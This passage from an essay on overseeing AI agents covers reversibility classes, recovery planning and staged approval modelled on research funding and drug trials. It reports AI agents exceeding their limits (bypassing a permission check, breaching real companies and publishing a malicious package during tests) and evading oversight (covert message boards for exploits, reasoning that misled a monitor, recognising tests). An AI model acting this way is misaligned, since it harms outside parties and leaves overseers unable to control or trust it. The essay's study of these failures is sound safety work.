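The story rests on Andrew's own account, and he works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) also covered the story. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber-security agency, issued a notice about it, but relied on the original ABC News report. OpenClaw's creator told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse such actions. Even if Andrew embellished, the combination he described is easy to imagine in any system that checks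 permissions for one operation but not for its opposite.

Undoing a change also achieves little if the agent makes it again. Axios reports that agents in OpenAI's internal tests had found a way to leave messages for later agents and used it to swap exploits and passwords. Researchers who did not know about this message board wiped it while dealing with a server outage. Within two days the agents had found another way to communicate.

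### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The examples here are from a hospital:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing changed | Reading the theatre schedule | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent writes back a saved state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
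| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget that someone has approved |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can log in | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Emailing a patient's record to a stranger | Never act without explicit permission |

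An action's worst effect determines its class. Software assigns classes by fixed rules, which can depend on exactly what the agent asks a tool to do, and treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. A deployment can lower a file edit to R1 by saving a copy first, but the edit can't go ahead until the software has confirmation that the copy was saved.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 tools in R0 (no change) and 115, or 21.5%, in R4 (irreversible). Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are irreversible and only 31 are restorable. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the agent actions it examined as irreversible. The figures differ partly because the definitions do, and partly because Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once while Anthropic counted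 actions, and an agent may read hundreds of files for every email it sends.

The classes are only as reliable as the judgement used to assign them. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with AI help and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings (50.7%) matched the registry. The check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them.

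Agreement between the review and the registry varied widely by class. The review matched the registry on 28 of the 34 R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools. Of the 31 tools that the registry listed as restorable, the review agreed on one and put the other 30 in a more severe class. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so the match across the whole registry would probably be higher than the sample average, at around 74% if the same rates held in each class. That higher figure is of little use to an approver, who seldom needs help with the extremes and has more difficulty with actions that someone says they can undo.

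Part of the dispute concerns side effects that other people can see. When an agent moves a meeting, for example, the calendar may automatically email everyone invited. The registry's test is whether the agent can move the meeting back, so the agent could act alone. A stricter reviewer would also count the emails, which nobody can recall, and wouldn't let the agent act alone. Neither reading is obviously wrong.

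Toolmakers can also attach their own hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi could compare these hints with the registry for 481 tools, and the classes differed for 118. An agent relying on the hints could have used 20 tools without the approval that the registry required. The hints cannot express compensation, and the standard includes a warning not to trust hints from an untrusted source.

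### Does sorting actions help the approver?

Waghmare and Sufi tested what an approval rule based on these classes would have stopped by applying it to recordings of 2,158 earlier runs, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, researchers had hidden malicious instructions in the text that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of these.

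Waghmare and Sufi's class-based rule would have stopped to ask for approval before all 29 harmful actions. A simple rule that allowed reading and asked before any change would have caught 18. The other 11 involved visiting web pages, which looks harmless but can leak data, because an agent can put a password or a patient's name into the web address it requests. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the class-based rule treats any action that could send information outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, their rule also caught only 18.

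The classes themselves therefore added little to the simple rule in this test. The benefit came from noticing that two harmless-looking steps could add up to a disclosure. The 29 cases were also selected from the 47, and all came from a single model.

The classes also did not reduce the number of approval requests. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the class-based rule would have produced 1,904 requests and the simple rule 1,895, or about 1.6 per run for each. Sorting out the reversible changes lets the agent make more of them alone only if enough changes qualify as restorable, and in the registry few did. Saving copies beforehand hardly helped either. Of the 59 times an agent added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for a restorable edit, and only one of those was in a run without an attack.

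Even when asked, approvers may not stop a harmful action. If approvers did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, they would stop about four of the 29 harmful actions.

### When undoing destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also made changes and then reversed them to test whether undoing works. In one experiment, an agent's tool edited a file, someone else edited a different paragraph, and then a program restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This returned the file exactly to its earlier state, which erased the other person's work. The result was the same for all four versions of the file.

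Two methods that took more care did better. One restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the decision to a person. The other compared the versions and removed only the agent's change, which worked when the agent's edit and the later edit were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it also left the decision to a person.

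The same thing happened in a database. The tool created a table, someone added a row, and undoing the creation deleted both the table and the row. A check that compared the database with its original state would have reported a perfect recovery. In Git, which programmers use to keep a history of their code, a command to remove the latest change removed a colleague's later change from the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk.

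None of these failures would have occurred if the undo had come before anyone else touched the file. Reversibility therefore has a time limit, and the limit depends on other people. In the worked example, suppose people notice half of the bad results, but late enough that undoing one costs 10 instead of 3. The plan's value falls from 1.4 to

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20) = 0.

Whether an action can be undone can depend as much on the circumstances as on the action itself. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a plain text box in a browser, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore command. Chromium and Firefox recovered the draft, but Safari returned an empty box. With a more elaborate text editor, all three lost it. The test conditions differed somewhat between browsers, so the browser itself may not be the cause. An approver who had seen the agent recover a draft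 in one set-up would still have been wrong to count on recovery in another.

### Working out the recovery first

An approver can ask for a recovery plan before the work starts. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically searches for such a plan each time an agent proposes an action. The plan is a sequence of further actions that would reverse the proposed one, and the system blocks the action if it finds no plan that is good enough.

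The search relies on a catalogue that a person writes for each field, such as airline bookings. For each tool, the catalogue lists which other tool reverses it and how completely. An exact reversal scores up to 1. A reversal that works only under some condition, such as a deadline, scores nearly as much if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Compensation with some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less, and an action that consumes something for good or has effects outside the system scores 0. The recovery sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

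score of sequence = min(score of step 1, …, score of step n).

If the score is below 0.80, the system refuses the action and shows which step was the problem, so the approver can inspect it. A hospital manager who can't follow the reasoning behind a new theatre schedule may well be able to judge whether five listed steps would restore the old one.

Kang and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks with six AI models in three fields. Task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. The gains were clearest in airline tasks, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, five of the six models did worse. The system often refused to process returns and exchanges there, which a customer may legitimately want even though they have effects outside the shop's database.

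It isn't clear that the recovery sequences caused the gains. In a separate test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed every type of reversal except exact reversals. The airline catalogue contained none of these, so the system refused nearly every action that would change something. Scores still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a weak model that makes many bad bookings, refusing almost everything may be enough to improve the average score.

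The scores measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the system never carried out its recovery sequences. Undo commands often failed or erased something in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, so an untested sequence is not yet a dependable safeguard. An approver could ask someone to rehearse it on a copy before relying on it. Waghmare and Sufi's classes also depend on what people wrote down in advance, and neither system would have accounted for the gym's missing permission unless its catalogue covered that booking software.

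### Training agents to avoid irreversible effects

Earlier researchers tried to build the preference for reversible actions into the agent during training. One method, from 2017, trained an agent to reset its surroundings as well as to do its task, so that it could avoid situations it couldn't reliably leave. Another, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalised the agent for cutting off future possibilities. They called their measure relative reachability:

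D = (1/N) Σₓ max(r(s′, x) − r(s, x), 0).

Here s is the state after the agent acts, and s′ is the state that would have followed if it had done nothing. The sum runs over all N possible states x. r(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (it never can) to 1 (it is already there). During training, the agent receives its task reward minus β × D, where the designer chooses β.

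Suppose there are ten possible states, and r is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for one it can't. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all ten. If it breaks a vase, it can reach only the five in which the vase is broken, so D is 0.5. An agent that carries the vase to another shelf can carry it back, so it gets no penalty. The comparison with doing nothing matters because the world also changes by itself. If the penalty used the starting state instead, the agent would have a reason to stop other people from changing anything.

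D is in effect a crude option value that counts the remaining choices regardless of how good they are. Losing a state in which a patient is alive counts the same as losing one in which a chair stands by the window. The method suited small simulated worlds, where a program could list every state, but nobody can list the states of a hospital's computer system. Recent systems for language-model agents, such as the two above, check each action before it happens and do not change the training.

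### Many small steps

Suppose an agent moves a hospital's clinics to a new appointment system, one clinic a week. Each move is reversible when it is made, because the staff could return to the old system the next morning. But a year later the hospital can't go back, because the people who ran the old system have left, its records are out of date, and patients have appointments that exist only in the new one.

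The length of the chain is one reason. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, analyse how an agent should respond when its user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Their theory assumes that the cost of going back never falls as the number of steps to undo increases. In the worked example, if each step costs only 0.5 to undo but nobody notices the problem for 40 steps, the reversal costs 20, as much as the loss it was meant to prevent. The chance of success can shrink too. If each reversal works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a hundred in a row all work is

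0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A rule that scores a sequence by its weakest step, as POLAR does, doesn't account for the number of steps. If every step scored 0.9, the sequence would score 0.9 whether it had two steps or two hundred.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together, as when an agent reads a private file and then visits a web page. Waghmare and Sufi's session tracking can handle that combination because somebody knew in advance that reading followed by sending is dangerous. For a strategy without precedent, nobody may know which combinations to look for.

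Zhai and colleagues offer a partial answer. When the instructions change, their method finds the earliest costly or irreversible action that conflicts with the new ones, goes back to just before it, and keeps everything earlier. In tests with simulated tools and tasks of 12 to 15 steps, this worked about as well as starting from scratch, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Part of a long chain of actions can thus be undone without discarding the rest. But the user in these tests announced the change, and every tool was labeled with its correct class. In the hospital, nobody announces a change, and the move did not become a mistake in any particular week.

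The objection is strong against an approver who checks only single actions, but weaker against one who asks every few weeks whether the hospital could still return to its state before the work began. The approver has to compare against that original state, because last week's state will always look close enough to restore. A pause between stages is a convenient time to ask this and to test the return on one clinic rather than assume it would work.

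Keeping the option to return to the old system costs money, since someone has to maintain that system and know how to use it. In the worked example, where people notice half of the bad results in time, the plan is worth approving only if the approver spends no more than 1.4 on this.

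## Approving work in stages

A hospital that moves its clinics to a new appointment system one at a time can see how the first clinic copes before it moves the second. It can't foresee whether the whole move will succeed, but it can learn more while only one clinic is at risk. Research funders and drug regulators have built procedures for committing in stages like this.

### Paying to find out

Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 0.1 chance of paying 80. Its expected value is

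0.1 × 80 − 10 = −2,

so an approver who has to fund all of it or none should refuse. Now suppose the proposer can split the work. The first stage costs 2 and ends in a test that 30% of projects pass, including every project that would eventually succeed. The second stage costs 8, and the approver pays for it only if the project passes. The value becomes

0.1 × 80 − 2 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.6.

The approver saves an average of 5.6 per project by not spending 8 on the 70% that fail the test, though a project is no more likely to succeed than before. The approver doesn't have to understand the project to save this, as long as the test separates hopeless projects from promising ones. Grant panels can hardly tell good applications apart on paper, so they might do better to give small grants to more of them and wait for the first results.

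The cheaper stage has to come first. If the first stage cost 8 and the second 2, the value would be 0.1 × 80 − 8 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.6, and the approver should refuse again. With the cheaper stage first, the test can be quite poor. If it still passed 30% of projects, the plan would break even when the test wrongly stopped 45% of the winners.

The approver also has to stop projects that fail the test. If they let through a share k of those projects, the value is 3.6 − 5.6k, which falls below zero once k exceeds about 64%.

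### Milestones at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, funds energy technology that industry is unlikely to support alone. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency's awards average $2.3 million and initially run for between six months and four years. Before work starts, the researchers agree on technical milestones with a programme director. They report every quarter, and the director rates the project green, yellow or red. Red means that the project has missed a major "go/no-go" milestone and may not recover.

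Being able to stop a project later makes it easier to take chances at the start. Forty-nine percent of ARPA-E's projects would not have received money if the agency had funded the applications with the best review scores. Among applications with the same average score, directors were more likely to choose those that reviewers disagreed about, much as Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest funders should.

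ARPA-E seldom stops a project, though. It had ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, about 6%, and 22 of those were rated red in their last quarter. Yet 39% of projects had at least one red quarter. Directors have some reason to be patient, because a red project had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter. A rule that closed every project after two red quarters might close one that was red because its leader had been ill.

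Directors change the milestones as well. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and a director may lower a target that proves too ambitious or raise one that was too easy. This suits exploratory work, where the original target may turn out to be wrong. But milestones are a weaker check if the team can renegotiate them after missing them.

Goldstein and Kearney's *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) used the agency's internal data to study these decisions. Staff adjusted budgets and timelines more in response to poor results than to good ones. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Staff may have correctly picked out the weaker projects, or the cuts may have disrupted the work, but nobody knows what the projects would have produced with full funding.

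Stopping a project can be personally difficult. Jennifer Gerbi, ARPA-E's acting director from 2021 to 2023, writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* that the researcher in charge may be the director's peer, or a past or future employer. Directors find it easier to close a project when they can move its money to a better one. A former DARPA programme manager writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* that government tends never to end anything it has started. He puts the unofficial success rate for such agencies at 5–30% of programmes. If ARPA-E's projects succeed about as rarely, most failed projects still run to the end, and the agency saves much less than the approver in the worked example.

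Frequent stopping can also discourage exploration. The National Academies cite work by the economist Gustavo Manso, who argues that strict termination rules suit incremental improvements, while exploration needs long time horizons and tolerance of early failure. The calculation above assumes that researchers would propose the same project with or without a test after the first stage. If they expect the funder to stop them at the first bad result, they may choose work that is sure to pass the test but has little chance of paying 80.

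### The first dose

A funder that stops a project after its first stage loses some money, but if the first stage of the laboratory's lung compound test goes badly, somebody has already been hurt. The researchers therefore have to make that stage safe as well as informative.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) explains how to choose the starting dose. Researchers find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in the most relevant animal and estimate the dose that would give a person the same exposure. They also use animal and human tissue to estimate the smallest dose that should have any biological effect in people. Their starting point depends on how well they understand the drug's target and how far they trust the animal results. They then usually reduce the dose further by a safety factor to allow for risks such as a new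 type of drug or effects that are hard to reverse.

For healthy volunteers, the first dose should normally be too low to produce the drug's intended effect. For patients, the aim is a safe dose with minimal effect, although a very low dose may be inappropriate for someone who is gravely ill.

### TGN1412

In March 2006, six healthy men in London received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system. Attarwala recounts in *TGN1412* (2010) that monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. The men got 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 1/500 of the monkeys' weekly dose. Regulators in Britain and Germany had approved the trial.

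The staff infused the men only about ten minutes apart. Within minutes of receiving the drug, the men began to react. Their T cells were releasing large amounts of cytokines, signalling proteins that cause inflammation. The staff gave the sixth man the drug even though the first was already ill. All six suffered multiple organ failure and needed intensive care, but they all survived.

Cytokine levels had already risen moderately in the monkeys, and the trial's briefing document warned that a dangerous release of cytokines was possible. The document also stated, without a citation, that the part of the receptor that the drug binds to was identical in monkeys and humans. A later review reported differences of up to 4%.

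Britain's drug regulator found some failings, including poor medical records and a doctor without the right qualifications. But it found no fault in the drug's manufacture or the trial procedure, and attributed the injuries to an unexpected biological effect. A process check that compared the staff's actions with the plan would therefore have missed the main problem, which was that the plan let them dose all six men before they knew how the first would react.

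The reaction came so quickly that a longer wait would probably have spared five of the men. Only a lower dose, or no dose at all, could have protected the first man.

### Spacing people and doses

The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007. It revised the guideline in 2017, after a volunteer died in a French trial of another compound, BIA 10-2474. In the current version, the agency expects researchers to give the drug to one person in each group before the others, a practice known as sentinel dosing. If the trial uses a placebo, a second person can receive it at the same time. A company that wants to skip this step has to give a scientific reason.

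The wait between the first person's dose and the next depends on how long the drug stays in the body, how it acts and how much the researchers still don't know. The guideline doesn't set a standard number of hours. The researchers must review all the data from the first person before anyone else in the group gets a dose. The guideline also suggests that a slow infusion may be better than a quick injection, since a doctor can stop it partway through.

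Researchers must treat each group, review its results and look again at the earlier groups before the next group can start. Suppose the laboratory's plan requires 48 hours of safety data from each patient before researchers raise the dose. If a patient falls ill on the seventh day, the researchers may already have decided to raise it, but the next review can still take the illness into account. The company may take longer over a review if the plan allows it, but it needs an amendment to shorten one.

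The plan must also state the largest dose increase allowed from one group to the next, the maximum number of groups and the highest exposure anyone may receive. Increases should be smaller if the drug's effects rise steeply with the dose or if doctors might not detect harm before it becomes serious or irreversible. For example, the laboratory might triple the dose at first, then raise it by only half as it approaches the level that damaged animals' livers.

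### What a clean stage rules out

Suppose n people receive a drug and none of them is harmed. The usual way to put an upper limit on the true rate of harm is to find the rate at which such luck would have only a 5% chance:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large groups, this is close to 3 divided by n. By the same reasoning, a model could still have a failure rate of about 1% after 300 harmless tasks.

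| People treated without harm | Highest plausible rate of harm (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

One unharmed volunteer is very little evidence that a drug is safe, but dosing one volunteer first would have exposed the danger of TGN1412, which injured everyone who took it. The chance that the first person reveals a harm equals the rate of that harm. If the laboratory's compound injures one patient in ten, the first patient will be unharmed nine times out of ten, and all six patients in a group will be unharmed about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Sentinel dosing therefore protects people from drugs that harm nearly everyone, but only large groups can reveal rare harms. To bring the upper limit on the injury rate down to one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 patients without a single injury.

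Even these limits rest on two assumptions: that any harm appears before the stage ends, and that the next stage resembles the last.

A short pilot can miss harm that comes late, as happened with fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Attarwala recounts that researchers gave it to 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first saw no sign of liver damage. By the formula, 43 clean results would put the rate of harm at no more than about 7%. But in the thirteenth week of the next study, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients still developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants. The 7% limit applied only to harm that showed within a few weeks, so a larger pilot of the same length could have missed the damage too.

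Drug trials deliberately break the assumption of similarity by giving each group a higher dose than the one before. If six patients take 10 milligrams without harm, researchers cannot use that result alone to put a limit on the harm at 30. To estimate that harm, they also use what they know about how effects grow with dose, mostly from animals and earlier groups, and they raise the dose in small steps in case they are wrong.

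A small trial of an AI agent's novel strategy may not show what will happen at full scale, and there may be no other evidence to go on. Suppose a hospital tries an agent's new operating schedule in one theatre for a month, and it works well. If ten theatres then use the schedule, twelve patients might need the recovery room's eight beds at once. Even a year-long trial in one theatre would not have revealed this problem, because one theatre could never fill the beds.

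### Loosening oversight by the number of patients

Utah began a staged trial of an AI prescriber in October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

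If physicians found nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the highest plausible rate of bad prescriptions would be about 3%. After 500 cases with nothing wrong, it would be 0.6%, which could still mean 60 bad prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients. A problem that affects one patient in a thousand would have about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of not appearing in the first 500 cases.

These figures assume that the physician recognises every bad prescription. If physicians notice only a share c of them, the limit is roughly

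3 / (c × n),

so if they notice half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%. Physicians who rarely find anything to correct may also become less attentive, as the testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands did. The reviewers could measure c as that study did, by planting a few unsuitable prescriptions.

A prescription can also look right and still cause a reaction weeks later, and the physician will learn of it only if the patient reports it. This risk is tolerable in the pilot because the AI may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Like a low starting dose, the list limits how bad an early mistake can be. If the state later let the same AI prescribe tablets, its clean record would be much weaker evidence of its safety.

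### A sealed stage that was open

Developers often run the first stage of an AI agent's work in an isolated environment where the agent can't affect anything real. Anthropic does this when it tests how well its Claude models can break into computer systems. The model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve information hidden on another machine. Anthropic runs these tests without the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released models, to measure the models' full ability.

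Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that some of these tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. Claude had been told that it had no internet access. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 test runs. The review found three incidents, and a later search found a fourth, which dated from January.

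In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It broke into the real company's systems and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their tools. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

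Nobody stopped the runs in time. Anthropic and Irregular didn't know about the internet connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Because Anthropic believed the tests were isolated, it had seen less need for other safeguards, so one configuration error left the outside systems with little protection. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the runs live could have exposed the problem sooner.

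The model's behavior was a weakness, as well as the isolation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised that view in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

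The model's explanations could also mislead a monitor. In its reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reviews records afterward, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic had already tested Mythos 5 for harmful behaviour, but the tests gave no warning of anything this severe. None of them had combined a cybersecurity task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the environment was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Better isolation would have prevented the four incidents,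 but an approver who later wants to connect an agent to real systems also needs to know how it behaves once it has access.

### When the agent recognises the test

An AI agent may act differently if it recognises a test, whereas a patient's liver reacts to a dose in the same way whether or not the dose is part of a trial. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report published with the model in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) say the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

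Suppose an agent recognises a share a of its test runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other runs tell the approver how it behaves in real work, so n clean runs are worth only

(1 − a) × n.

If the agent recognises 80% of the tests, 500 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 100 runs it doesn't recognise, and the highest plausible rate of harm rises from 0.6% to 3%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs can show how it behaves elsewhere. The approver usually doesn't know what share of the tests the agent recognises, and an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

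Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. Anthropic ran several models through a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake. It was right, so the figures may overstate the danger in real work. But Mythos 5 had drawn the same conclusion about the real internet, and an agent that is willing to cause harm in a simulation is dangerous whenever it mistakes the real world for one.

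An approver can avoid some of this uncertainty by making the first stage a small amount of real work, as drug trials and the Utah pilot do. The agent then has no simulation to recognise. Any harm is real too, so the work needs limits, such as a low dose or a short list of treatments. The agent may still be able to distinguish a stage in which a person approves everything from a later one in which nobody does.

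Random checks make that harder, provided the agent cannot tell which cases a person will read. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, ten of them bad, and a physician reads a random 5%. Even if the physician recognises every bad prescription they read, the chance of finding at least one in the first week is only about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Over four weeks the chance rises to 87%, but by then about 40 patients will have received a bad prescription.

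## Stopping rules and tripwires

A stopping rule settles what to do about a bad result before the work starts, when nobody yet has a reason to explain the result away. Without one, a physician who finds a bad prescription in the weekly sample has to decide whether to report it, or to correct it and wait to see whether there is another, while the AI goes on prescribing.

Suppose the laboratory decides to stop dosing if the lung compound raises two patients' liver enzymes above three times the normal limit. That rule has a measurement and a threshold, but it must also specify who reads the blood tests and how soon after each dose. It must also specify whether a bad result stops the next dose, the next dose increase or the whole trial, and who may restart. A 2016 trial in France had weaknesses in most of these parts.

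### The trial in Rennes

In July 2015 the contract research company Biotrial began giving healthy volunteers BIA 10-2474, an enzyme-blocking drug from the Portuguese firm Bial. In *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, Bird, Bailey and colleagues compared the protocol that the French regulator had approved with what investigators later found.

In the first part of the trial, eight groups took single doses that rose from 0.25 to 100 milligrams. In the second part, six volunteers in each group of eight took the drug every day for ten days, and the other two took a placebo. The protocol gave no doses for the second part. The companies were to choose them after evaluating safety and the "available" measurements of the drug in earlier volunteers' blood. They chose 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 milligrams for the first four groups, and 50 for the fifth.

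The protocol did not say when the measurements had to be "available" to Biotrial. The 50-milligram group started 18 days after the 20-milligram group finished, too soon for the 20-milligram group's blood results to be considered. The companies relied instead on results from the earlier 10-milligram group, which had taken a fifth of the new dose.

Those results mattered because a drug taken daily builds up. If a fraction r of each dose remains after a day, the amount in the body just after the fifth dose is

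50 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴) milligrams.

If half the BIA 10-2474 is gone after a day, the amount in the body comes to about 97 milligrams, just under the highest single dose tested in the first part. If it takes two days for half to go, the amount comes to about 141 milligrams, which is above that dose. The French expert committee found that the drug had a long half-life, which lengthened as the dose rose, but did not publish the measurements.

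Two volunteers in the 10-milligram group had also each had two episodes of disturbed vision, which investigators first described as double vision and later as blurred vision. The companies' safety committee, which was not required to have any independent members, judged that the drug was not the cause and let the 20-milligram group start.

On 10 January 2016, the fifth day of dosing at 50 milligrams, a volunteer developed a severe headache and disturbed vision, and by evening he was in hospital. The duty doctor who sent him there asked whether the drug might be responsible. A second volunteer also had symptoms that day. At about eight the next morning, staff gave the sixth dose to the seven remaining volunteers, five of whom were receiving the drug. The first man was in a coma before noon and died on 17 January. Four of the five on the drug fell ill and went to hospital within two days, and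 the fifth went as a precaution.

Bird and colleagues had sat on a working party that called for stricter rules after the TGN1412 trial, so they were not neutral about the French protocol. They also had to rely on newspapers for some of the symptoms, because the official accounts were incomplete and inconsistent. But the main faults they identify are in the protocol's text, which anyone can check.

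### A threshold that was hard to reach

The protocol contained stopping rules, but only as a guideline. The companies were not to raise the dose further if at least four volunteers in a group had severe drug-related reactions of the same kind. For significant changes in laboratory results, vital signs or heart tracings, the threshold was six volunteers, which was the number taking the drug in each group.

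If each of the six independently has a probability p of a severe reaction, the chance of reaching a threshold of t people is

P = Σ C(6, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to 6,

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from six.

| Reactions needed to trip the rule | Each volunteer's risk is 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 74% | 98% |
| 2 | 11% | 34% | 89% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 34% |
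| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.006% | 1.6% |

So even a drug that severely harmed half of those who took it would have passed the four-person rule about two times in three. The true chance of passing would have been higher, because the reactions had to be the same kind. For example, three headaches and three cases of double vision would not have tripped the rule.

Triggering the rule would not have prevented the sixth dose either, because the rule applied to dose increases from one group to the next. The sixth dose, given on the morning of 11 January, was 50 milligrams, the same as the day before.

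The European Medicines Agency changed nearly every part of this in its 2017 guideline:

| Part of the rule | Rennes protocol | 2017 guideline for healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Severe drug-related reactions of the same kind | Reactions of any kind that are at least possibly related to the drug |
| Threshold | Four volunteers in a group | One serious reaction, or severe ones in two volunteers in a group |
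| Who reads it | A committee of the two companies | A documented group, with independent experts considered |
| How fast | No schedule for the drug-level results | A review before the next group starts, with no delay for safety data |
| What stops | Increases in dose | All dosing, at once |

In this field, "serious" refers to the consequence, such as death or a stay in hospital, and "severe" refers to the intensity. Under the guideline, a company may restart without an amendment only if its review's conclusion falls fully within conditions the protocol set in advance.

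Under these rules, the first man's admission to hospital should have stopped the morning dose, provided someone accepted the drug as a possible cause, which the duty doctor had already suggested. Nobody can know how much stopping then would have helped the other volunteers, who had already taken five doses, but it would have been too late for the man who died. To protect him, someone would have had to act on the disturbed vision at 10 milligrams, and the guideline only asks companies to consider stopping for moderate reactions.

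A low threshold causes more false alarms. Suppose each volunteer has a 5% chance of a severe illness that is unrelated to the drug but that nobody can rule out as a reaction to it. A threshold of two would then halt a harmless trial about 3% of the time in any one group, and about 35% of the time at some point over thirteen groups. With a threshold of four, the chance of a false alarm over all thirteen groups is about 0.1%. In a trial of this kind, a false alarm means some days of review and perhaps another group of volunteers, so it makes sense to accept many of them to avoid one missed warning.

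### Looking at the results too often

False alarms do more harm in later trials. These trials may enrol thousands of patients who are already ill, some of whom will die whatever they take, so a single death is weak evidence that the drug is dangerous. A monitoring committee therefore compares the patients on the drug with those on the placebo, usually several times during the trial.

Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The 5% applies to a single look at the data. If the committee looks five times, at equal intervals, and stops the trial at the first significant difference, there is about a 14% chance that it will stop a trial of a drug that does nothing. The chance would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the five tests were independent, but it is lower because each look includes the data from earlier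 looks.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a way to keep the total at 5%. The committee measures the difference in standard errors, which indicate how far chance usually moves it. At look k of five, the trial stops only if the difference exceeds

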